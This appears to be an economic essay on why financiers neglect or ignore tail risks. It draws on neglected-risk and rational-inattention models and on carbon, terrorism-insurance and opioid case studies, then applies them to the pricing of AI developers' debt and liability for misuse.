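Investors give no weight to an outcome they don't think of. In *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility*, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2012) built a model with three possible outcomes, in which people consider only the two most likely. Investors want completely safe assets, so banks take a risky asset and promise investors the part of its income that everyone believes is certain.

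Suppose a bank owns a bundle of loans with these possible payouts:

| Outcome | Payout | Chance at first | Chance after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | $150 million | 80% | 74% |
| Downturn | $90 million | 11% | 12% |
| Recession | $40 million | 9% | 14% |

If everyone considers all three outcomes, the bank can promise investors $40 million. If everyone leaves out the recession, the bank promises $90 million and investors believe the debt is safe. The bad news then makes a recession more likely than a downturn, so investors start considering the recession instead of the downturn and realise that a recession would leave them with 44 cents on the dollar.

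The news would have lowered the expected payout on the debt from $85.5 million to $83 million, a fall of 3%, for someone who had considered every outcome from the start. Investors who want only safe assets now value the debt at less than half of what they had thought it was worth. They all try to sell, and the price can fall by more than half if banks lack the money to buy the debt back.

Gennaioli and colleagues see this pattern in the mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and in an earlier case. In the 1980s, investment banks designed mortgage securities to withstand early repayment, as long as homeowners behaved as they had in the past. When the Federal Reserve cut interest rates sharply in the early 1990s, homeowners refinanced more often than ever before, and prices fell even for the best-protected securities.

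By analogy, the senior debt that pays for Anthropic's chips could be vulnerable, because Broadcom's guarantee makes it look almost safe. If lenders ignored the possibility that Anthropic and Broadcom both fail, they would lend too much, and fairly minor news could make the debt's price fall sharply. But they may have considered that possibility and found it very unlikely.

The model also suggests that a written warning might have little effect, because people think of a neglected outcome only when news makes it more likely than one they already have in mind. In its 93 pages of risk factors, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophe was possible but gave them no reason to think it was more likely than disappointing sales.

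### Attention that goes where it pays

Investors may instead know about a risk and decide that studying it isn't worth their time. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews this theory, which the economist Christopher Sims founded. Understanding information takes effort even when the information is free, so people concentrate on whatever will most improve their decisions. They study a question more closely when more money is at stake, when the information is easier to use, and when they are more uncertain about the answer. An analyst can learn something new from a developer's sales figures every quarter, but can do little with a safety report that rates the risk "very low".

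Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2011), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, applied the theory to disasters. People in their model plan for normal times and for a rare event, and have a limited capacity for thinking, κ (kappa). In the simplest version, they give the rare event this much attention:

A = κ/2 + ¼ · log₂(R)

R is the probability of the rare event, multiplied by the loss from a mistake during it and by people's uncertainty about what to do, then divided by the same product for normal times. If A is negative, people give the event no attention.

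Suppose an analyst has an attention capacity of 4 and is equally uncertain about normal conditions and a rare event with a 0.5% chance of occurring. If a mistake costs the same in both situations, the analyst gives the rare event 2% of the available attention. That share rises to 23% if a mistake costs ten times as much in the rare event, and to 44% if it costs 100 times as much. An investor who expects victims to bear most of the damage has less at stake, so has less reason to study the danger.

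People who divide their attention this way are badly prepared for disasters. If an event is 1,000 times less likely than normal times, the expected loss from their mistakes during it is 1,000 times larger. The paper's example is the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, where staff had to vent a reactor after losing power but found that the emergency manual had no instructions for doing so without electricity.

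Limited liability makes people prepare even less for rare events. They already make worse decisions in those events, so the limit on their losses protects them more often there. People also prepare less if their best choice depends on what others do. This may apply to a fund manager whose clients compare returns with those of rival funds, since overlooking a risk does less damage to a career if everyone else overlooked it too. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt find that, under reasonable assumptions, it would be better for society if people with limited liability thought more about rare events than they choose to. The published version, *Lack of preparation for rare events* (2018), calls such people "consciously unprepared".

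Extinction is the clearest case for ignoring a risk on these grounds, since, as Axios remarked, existential risk is hard to hedge.

Rational inattention and neglect imply different reactions to a change in the law. Investors who had chosen not to study misuse would start studying it if a court made developers pay for the harm, because more of the investors' own money would be at stake. Investors who had never thought of misuse might not react until an attack brought it to mind, and would then react sharply. The two are hard to separate in practice because a court ruling can also draw attention to a danger.

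### Do shareholders charge for carbon emissions?

Carbon emissions are the largest test of whether shareholders demand higher returns from companies that harm outsiders. An emitter pays little for the damage until a government taxes or restricts its emissions, which makes much of the shareholders' risk indirect.

Bolton and Kacperczyk (2019), in *Do Investors Care about Carbon Risk?*, compared the returns and emissions of US companies from 2005 to 2017, separating a company's own emissions (scope 1) from those of the electricity, heat and steam it buys (scope 2) and those of its suppliers and customers (scope 3). Companies with higher total emissions earned higher returns, after adjusting for size and other characteristics known to predict returns. A typical difference in emissions between companies (one standard deviation) was associated with an extra return of 1.8% a year for scope 1, 2.9%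 for scope 2 and 4.0% for scope 3.

Investors can charge for risk by demanding a higher return, which lowers the price they will pay for shares. In the second section's example, raising the required return by 1.8 percentage points would cut the company's value from $1 trillion to about $690 billion. If the estimate is right, shareholders charge a great deal for a cost that governments have mostly not yet imposed.

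Investors seem to have begun charging for emissions only recently. Bolton and Kacperczyk found no such charge in the 1990s, assuming that emissions were spread across companies then as they were in 2005. They also found that large investors avoided companies with high direct emissions per dollar of sales, but only in salient industries (oil and gas, utilities and the motor industry).

Aswani, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023) dispute this result in *Are Carbon Emissions Associated with Stock Returns?* They found that more than 70% of the emissions figures in standard US databases are estimates by the data vendor, based almost entirely on a company's size, sales growth and industry, and on the year. Higher total emissions were associated with higher returns when the vendor had estimated them, but there was little sign of this when companies had reported the figures themselves. The original result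 may therefore reflect sales growth, which is good for shares, rather than carbon emissions.

Aswani and colleagues also object to using total emissions, because a company could halve its total by splitting in two without any reduction in overall emissions. They found no link between returns and emissions intensity, which is emissions divided by sales. Bolton and Kacperczyk had found none either, but they argue that totals matter more because governments are more likely to regulate the largest emitters. They have also suggested that companies that report their emissions may earn a smaller premium because disclosure reduces uncertainty.

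Studies can also match returns with emissions data that investors didn't yet have. Zhang (2024), in *Carbon Returns across the Globe*, found that US investors typically receive emissions data ten months after a company's financial year ends. If higher output raises both a factory owner's emissions and its share price in 2015, a study that matches 2015 returns with 2015 emissions will show that they rose together, although investors didn't see the emissions figure until late 2016. When Zhang used only data that investors already had, shares in US companies with high emissions intensity returned 0.39% a month less than shares in those with low intensity from 2009 to 2021.

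Investors may have priced carbon risk even though dirtier companies' shares had low returns. If investors grew more worried during those years, they would have sold those shares, lowering realized returns while the return they demanded was rising. Suppose a share costs 30 times its yearly dividend, and investors start to demand an extra 0.1 percentage points a year. The price falls by about 3% immediately, and the higher return takes about 30 years to make up the loss. The same could happen with AI. Developers' shares would do badly when investors first started demanding extra return for misuse risk, and a study of average returns could miss that demand or wrongly suggest that investors accept lower returns for bearing the risk.

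*Understanding the Pricing of Carbon Emissions* (Crosignani, Osambela and Pritsker, 2025) lists seven studies of US and international shares. Three found higher returns for heavier emitters, three found lower returns and one found no link. After correcting for the immediate fall in price, the paper concludes that investors charge for emissions intensity. This result excludes electricity companies, for which higher intensity went with lower returns. A few of them emit so much that including them weakens the result.

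These researchers disagree about the average charge, but several find that it depends on the law. Crosignani and colleagues found that their result came mainly from the years after the 2015 Paris climate agreement. *Global Pricing of Carbon-Transition Risk* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2022) covers 14,400 companies in 77 countries and reports a larger premium for total emissions where domestic climate policy was stricter. Zhang also found higher returns for emitters in such countries, after allowing for unexpected changes in public concern and policy. Shareholders therefore seem able to charge for harm before a company has to pay for it, provided they can see a government moving to make it pay.

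### Suppliers' and customers' emissions

Downstream misuse resembles the emissions of a company's customers more than the company's own, because somebody else does the harm with the company's product. Bolton and Kacperczyk found the largest premium for scope 3, which includes customers' emissions. *Do Investors Care About Carbon Risk?* (2019), an early summary of their work, reported that when they compared companies only with others in the same industry, the effect of a company's own emissions disappeared and the scope 3 effect became stronger.

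The data are too weak to treat this as encouraging evidence that investors look beyond a company's own conduct. Companies had rarely reported scope 3 emissions, so the vendor estimated them from figures on how much each industry buys from the others. The objection about estimated data is therefore strongest for scope 3 emissions, the ones that most resemble misuse.

### What banks charge for social harm

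Banks appear to charge borrowers slightly more for some kinds of social harm. The finance researchers Allen Goss and Gordon Roberts studied nearly 4,000 loans to US companies and found that borrowers with social responsibility problems paid 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points more than others. On Anthropic's full $15 billion credit line, that would be $10.5 million to $27 million a year. Banks were more sensitive to these problems when the loan had no collateral. Some of the problems, such as hazardous waste, already carried legal costs, so the result doesn't show that banks charged for harm that no law covered.

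Bank lending to fossil fuel companies is a cleaner test. Manthos Delis, Kathrin de Greiff and Steven Ongena compared loans from before and after 2015. They found that banks began charging companies with large fossil fuel reserves extra for the risk that climate policy would leave those reserves unusable only after 2015. Scientists had understood the physical danger for decades, so the 2015 Paris agreement probably mattered more to banks than any discovery about the climate.

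Ehlers, Packer and de Greiff found that large corporate loans included a charge for carbon emissions after the Paris agreement, though it was low compared with the risks some borrowers faced. The charge covered only emissions from the borrower's own operations, not those of its suppliers and customers. If banks treated AI developers the same way, they would charge for the risk of an accident during a developer's own testing before they charged for the risk of a criminal misusing its model.

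### Terrorism insurance before and after September 2001

Before September 2001, US insurers generally covered terrorism in ordinary commercial property policies without charging for it separately. The attacks of 11 September cost them more than $30 billion. Most reinsurers refused to cover terrorism when contracts came up for renewal in January 2002, and by early that year 45 states had allowed insurers to exclude it. In November 2002, Congress committed the federal government to sharing future losses and required insurers to offer the cover again. Customers could now see a separate price, and only about a quarter of large US businesses bought the cover in 2003.

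A bomb at the World Trade Center in 1993 killed six people and cost insurers about $500 million. In Britain, insurers stopped fully covering terrorism after a large bomb in London in 1992, and the government helped set up a shared insurance pool the following year. US insurers still did not charge for terrorism risk, and would do so only after a loss that was large compared with their capital.

This looks more like neglect than a sensible way to save effort, since the stakes were high and the British example was easy to study. But Warren Buffett, whose company owned a large reinsurer, told shareholders afterwards that he had recognised the danger before the attacks and had not acted on it. An insurer can know about a risk without having a person or a rule that puts it into the price.

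Insurers sought AI exclusions before any AI disaster had cost them tens of billions of dollars, perhaps because they had learned from terrorism and silent cyber cover to look for risks their policies didn't mention.

### When opioid makers' financiers reacted

The harm from opioids was visible long before it threatened the companies that made them. Purdue Pharma's parent company pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading the public about its painkiller OxyContin, and the case cost Purdue and its executives more than $600 million. By 2017, opioids were killing more than 47,000 Americans a year. Purdue was privately owned, so it had no share price for the case to affect, and the other makers could treat the case as one company's misconduct.

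In 2017, states and cities began suing the opioid industry in large numbers, and a group of pension funds, religious investors and others started pressing makers and distributors to report on the risks. Markets reacted most clearly in 2019, when a trial and settlement talks put dollar figures on the companies' liability. In August, an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $572 million in a public nuisance case, which the company later won on appeal. Its shares rose because the state had asked for about $17 billion. Investors must already have marked the shares down somewhat for the case, or the award would have been bad news.

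Mallinckrodt, a smaller maker with heavy debts, was much more exposed. Its shares fell by more than a third in one day in September 2019, after a report that it had hired advisers on restructuring its debt. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2020. It agreed to pay about $1.7 billion to settle opioid claims, but a second bankruptcy in 2023 cut those payments by $1 billion. Its financiers and the victims competed for the same money, as in the earlier judgment-proof examples.

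Mallinckrodt's shares had been falling since 2015, partly because of criticism of the price of its most profitable drug and a decline in generic drug prices. The timing therefore doesn't prove that lawsuits alone moved the shares. A study would have to separate these other causes from the litigation.

Financiers also charged victims of the opioid crisis more. Kimberly Cornaggia and colleagues found that opioid abuse hurt US local governments' finances and raised their borrowing costs. In its analysis of AI-enabled cyberattacks, S&P likewise considers the credit risk to the victims.

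### Seven factors and five AI risks

The theories and the four records suggest seven factors that make financiers more likely to charge for a harm:

- a loss has already happened and people connect it with a named company;
- the law makes that company pay, or seems likely to;
- the amount appears in its accounts;
- rating agencies have a place for it in their methods;
- the company has to disclose it;
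- the cost is likely to arrive before the loan ends or the investor sells;
- nobody else bears the loss first.

The evidence is strongest that law makes a risk visible to financiers, as it did for carbon and opioids. The disputes about carbon data suggest that a figure is useful only if it arrives in time and measures the harm itself. The view that inclusion in a rating method matters is mostly an inference from banks' practice of leaving much of the repricing of loans, such as Anthropic's credit line, to rating agencies. Nobody has tested all these factors together.

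The table applies the factors to AI developers. The entries describe the situation in late 2026, except for the last row, which is an inference by analogy with the older industries.

| Factor | Compute commitments | Copyright | Self-harm suits | Misuse for cyberattack | Mass-casualty catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at a named company | No default, but missed sales targets at OpenAI | Yes, $1.5 billion at Anthropic | Deaths and lawsuits, but no large award | Attacks using Claude, but victims bore most of the harm | No |
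| Legal attribution | Yes, by contract | Often clear, because the developer made the copies | In dispute | Unsettled | Untested |
| Figure in the accounts or filing | Yes, $895.4 billion at Anthropic | Yes, $1.2 billion still owed in June | No widely reported figure | No | No |
| Place in a rating method | Yes | Through its effect on cash | Mainly once claims are large | For victims, but not clearly for developers | None reported |
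| Required disclosure | Yes, with amounts | Yes, with amounts once a loss is probable | Yes, if material | Yes, if material, but without estimates | Yes, if material, but without estimates |
| Cost within the loan or holding period | Yes, nearly $70 billion within 12 months | Yes | Probably | The attack may be, but a judgment could take years | Could happen in any year |
| Nobody else bears the loss first | Yes for shareholders, no for senior chip lenders | Mostly | No, families do until they win | No, victims and their insurers do | No, victims and governments do |
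| Charge expected by analogy | Large | Moderate and fairly precise | Small, rising sharply after a large award | Small for developers, larger for victims | Very small until law or an event changes it |

Self-harm suits are the risk most likely to become more visible to financiers soon. They resemble the opioid cases just before the first large awards, when investors knew about the deaths but had few figures to use in pricing the risk. A large jury award against OpenAI would provide several of the missing figures. It could also help lenders assess misuse risk if the court explained when another person's actions reduce what a developer owes.

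Financiers may take longer to charge developers for the risk that their models contribute to cyberattacks. The opioid record suggests that financiers could see such harm for years before they charge the company whose product contributed to it.

### Where the comparisons fail

Thousands of companies emit carbon every year, so investors can compare heavy emitters with light ones. An AI catastrophe may happen once or never, and only a handful of companies build frontier models. Researchers therefore couldn't repeat the carbon studies on AI developers, even if every developer published a perfect measure of danger.

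A government can also tax carbon while the harm is building up, which gives lenders years to adjust. A biological attack could do all its damage before lenders had time to raise their interest rates. Terrorism is a closer parallel in that respect, but the insurers who paid for the 2001 attacks had agreed to cover the victims' buildings, whereas a developer's lenders and shareholders have not agreed to cover strangers' losses.

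Opioid litigation is a poor guide to how courts will treat AI misuse, because opioid makers marketed the drugs for the use that caused much of the addiction. AI developers prohibit the use of their models for attacks and try to block it, so a developer could argue that it is less responsible for the resulting harm.

Purdue misled doctors and the public about how addictive its drug was, whereas AI developers have warned publicly that their products could be catastrophic, so financiers in 2026 have less excuse for surprise than opioid investors had. But if they have heard the warnings and decided that others will bear most of the loss, more warnings of the same kind will give them little reason to change how they price the risk.
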